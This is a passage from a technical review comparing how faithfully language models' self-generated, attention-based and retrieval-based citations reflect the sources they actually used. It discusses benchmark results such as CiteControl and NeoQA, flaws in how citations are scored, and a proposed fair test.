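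The average score in this example was 0.97 out of 1. Even if removing a passage always changed all the citations, the new answers would have shared less than 4% of their words with the original on average. Every passage must have scored at least about 0.65, including the two that supposedly had little influence. Ten passages are unlikely to have each determined nearly every word of an answer to a yes-or-no question. More likely, the model phrased its answer differently whenever the prompt changed, or the comparison counted differences in format.

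Faizan and Alharthi prove that, if the model is confident at each step, its wording changes only when its next-token distribution changes substantially. The proof doesn't help when two wordings are almost equally likely, because a tiny change in the distribution can then switch the output from one to the other. Their settings also limited citations to two, so with eight passages classified as influential, at least six had to go uncited, however faithful the model was.

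A single reliable case could show that correct citations can miss influential passages, but not how often they do. Because of the measure used, this example doesn't firmly establish that they can. Removing the passages again and scoring the original answer by forced decoding would be more convincing.

### Generated, attention-based and retrieved citations

*Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) provides the broadest direct comparison. To separate bad citations from bad answers, its benchmark, CiteControl, scores citations only on questions that the model answered correctly, because a model can't cite good evidence for a false claim. The benchmark uses four datasets in which the required documents are known, and measures recall, the share of those documents that the citations include.

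In the first test, 18 models generated their own citations. When one document contained all the evidence, models with at least 3 billion parameters found it more than 95% of the time. Questions that required evidence from several documents were harder. On MuSiQue, recall was 54% for Llama 3.1 8B and 87% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the best model tested. Models usually cited the document that stated the final answer and left out those needed for earlier steps.

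They then built Citention, which scores each document with several methods and takes a weighted sum of the scores. The generated score is the probability the model gave to the citation marker. The attention-based methods include AT2, which learns from removal effects, and QRHead, which uses the heads that attend most to relevant documents in training examples. Dragon is a search model that compares the documents with the question and answer. The table shows average recall on CiteControl.

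| Model | Generated | AT2 | QRHead | Dragon | All methods combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.2 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 85.1 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7 | 82.5 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 91.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.9 | 81.1 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 71.1 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 86.2 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.8 | 79.9 | 66.6 | 85.9 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.3 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 85.5 | 93.8 |

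Combining attention with Dragon beat generated citations for every model. When Buchmann and Gurevych included two further datasets, of questions about scientific papers and summaries of government reports, the overall average rose from 76.8 to 81.3 for Qwen3 32B and from 68.9 to 85.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The combination helps because the two methods make different mistakes. Attention is good at finding the document that states the answer, and Dragon is better at finding documents for earlier steps because it also uses the question.

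Neither kind of citation scores consistently higher. Attention-based citations scored higher than self-citations for the Llama models and lower for the Qwen models. Dragon has no access to the language model's computation, so it can't measure what influenced the answer, yet it outscored both attention methods for five of the six models. A high score on this benchmark is therefore not by itself evidence of faithfulness.

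Buchmann and Gurevych want citations that help people verify an answer, and they require a model to cite the relevant documents even if it has already learned what they contain. One of their example questions is about a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that the capital is Kinshasa, and another dates the coup there to 28 March 2004. A model that cites only the second document fails. But many models have already learned that Kinshasa is the capital, and if they leave out the first document, their citations may accurately show which documents they used.

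### How the scoring decides the winner

Suppose a sentence has a probability of 0.60 with all the passages in the prompt, 0.59 without passage P and 0.20 without passage Q. P implies the sentence and Q doesn't. One system cites P and another cites Q. An entailment model gives the citation to P a score of 1 and the citation to Q a score of 0. A removal test gives P a score of log(0.60/0.59), or 0.02, and Q a score of log(0.60/0.20), or 1.10. Which system ranks higher therefore depends on which scorer the researchers choose.

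The comparison becomes circular when a method and its test rely on the same signal. A system that uses an entailment model to choose its citations has an advantage when an entailment model scores them. Leave-one-out, ContextCite, SelfCite and AT2 all use the effects of removing context, directly or through training, so a removal test favours them. For the two further datasets, Buchmann and Gurevych fitted Citention's weights to the kind of support score they used to evaluate it. That is reasonable for a system meant to find support, but it makes the combined method even less a measure of influence.

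Removing a cited passage tests the model's behaviour, which checking entailment doesn't. But removal isn't a neutral test of faithfulness. When passages repeat each other, removing one may barely change the output, so a faithful citation can score close to zero. Attribution methods based on removal make the same mistake, so the test won't detect it.

The same problem affects Qi and colleagues' experiment on ELI5. They scored both sets of citations with an entailment model, so MIRAGE's higher recall shows only that its citations supported more of the answers.

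The scoring gives zero to a sentence without a citation, even if the model wrote it from memory and leaving it uncited is the faithful choice. MIRAGE's sentence-by-sentence threshold may add citations to such sentences, and the method gets credit whenever the cited passage happens to support them. Part of MIRAGE's gain could therefore come from citations that are correct but unfaithful, though the published scores can't show how large that part is.

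### A fair test

A fair test would compare both kinds of citation on the same answers, with passages edited so that the answer reveals its source. Suppose a model knows that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 and receives two passages that give the year. The experimenter changes the year to 1927 in passage 1 and 1938 in passage 2, and makes sure no other passage contains a clue.

| Year in the answer | Source | Faithful citation |
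|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Passage 1 | Passage 1 only |
| 1938 | Passage 2 | Passage 2 only |
| 1932 | Memory | None |
| Any other year, or several | Unknown | Leave out of the results |

The model writes its answer with citations. The experimenter records and deletes them, then runs the attribution method on the remaining text. The experimenter then checks whether each set of citations identifies the passage that supplied the year. The labels come from the answer itself, so they don't favour methods based on entailment, removal, gradients or attention.

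Some further precautions would matter:

- Both methods should be able to cite nothing, and the score should penalise extra citations. Otherwise, a method could win by citing every passage.
- Any threshold should come from separate examples.
- Conflicting years may make a model suspicious, so the test should include questions where only one passage gives the year and the fact is fictional.
- Some irrelevant passages should contain the same number in another role, such as the year of a photograph, to catch methods that only match words. The experimenter would have to check that the model gives the same answer without them.

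Even this test would cover only facts that a model can copy from one place. It wouldn't show which passages shaped a summary or an argument.

Several studies have tested parts of this question. Qi and colleagues compared both kinds of citation on the same answers, but didn't know what had influenced those answers. *Cited but Unused* could determine whether an answer came from the context or from the model's memory, but not which passage it came from, and it didn't test MIRAGE or any other method that reads attention or hidden states. Wallat and colleagues planted misleading words, but tested only self-citations.

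The closest approximation is NeoQA, one of the datasets in CiteControl. Its questions are about synthetic news articles, so a model can't have memorised the facts. Each question requires two of about 20 articles, for example to work out how many days passed between two events. A model that answers correctly without guessing must have used both. The table shows the share of the required articles that each method found.

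| Model | Generated | AT2 | QRHead | Dragon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.6 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.6 | 57.6 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.4 | 60.1 | 76.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 53.0 | 43.4 | 43.6 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.8 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.4 | 51.5 | 65.9 | 68.7 |

Guessing is a serious problem for some of these results because each question offers six answers. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 53% of the time with the articles and 34% without them, so many of its correct answers may have been guesses. Qwen3 32B scored 85% with the articles and 10% without them, so its correct answers almost certainly came from the articles. Its own citations included many more of those articles than either attention method identified.

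That result counts against any general claim that attribution is more faithful, but the attention wasn't measured on quite the same process that produced the answers. The Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Buchmann and Gurevych hid this reasoning when they measured attention because doing so improved the scores. A method that followed influence through the reasoning, as CAGE does, might have done better. The comparison also left out gradients and direct removal.

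None of these studies included every part of a fair test. The theoretical argument for attribution is sound within its limits, but the experiments haven't shown that attribution-based citations are more faithful than self-citations.

### Checking a claim and auditing a model

Someone who wants to check a claim needs a passage that supports it, whether or not the model used that passage. Systems for such readers can reasonably choose the citations that score best for support, even if they come from a search model that uses no information about how the answer was generated. In CiteControl's results on MuSiQue, models cited the required documents more completely when they could have answered without any documents, which hints that memory can help with this kind of citation.

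An auditor needs to know which sources the model used. If a company withdraws a faulty safety manual, it may need to find every answer that the manual influenced, including those that misread it or didn't cite it. Finding a supporting passage in another document wouldn't help, and a post-rationalised citation could send the auditor to the wrong source. Removal tests are worth the extra computation for this purpose, provided that the auditor also removes similar passages as a group.

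The two purposes lead to opposite rules for facts the model recalls from memory. Buchmann and Gurevych want the model to still cite a supporting document. Wallat and colleagues want it to cite nothing or to name "model memory" as the source, because they think people should be able to judge an answer by the credibility of the sources it came from. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how much misleading citations affect readers' trust.
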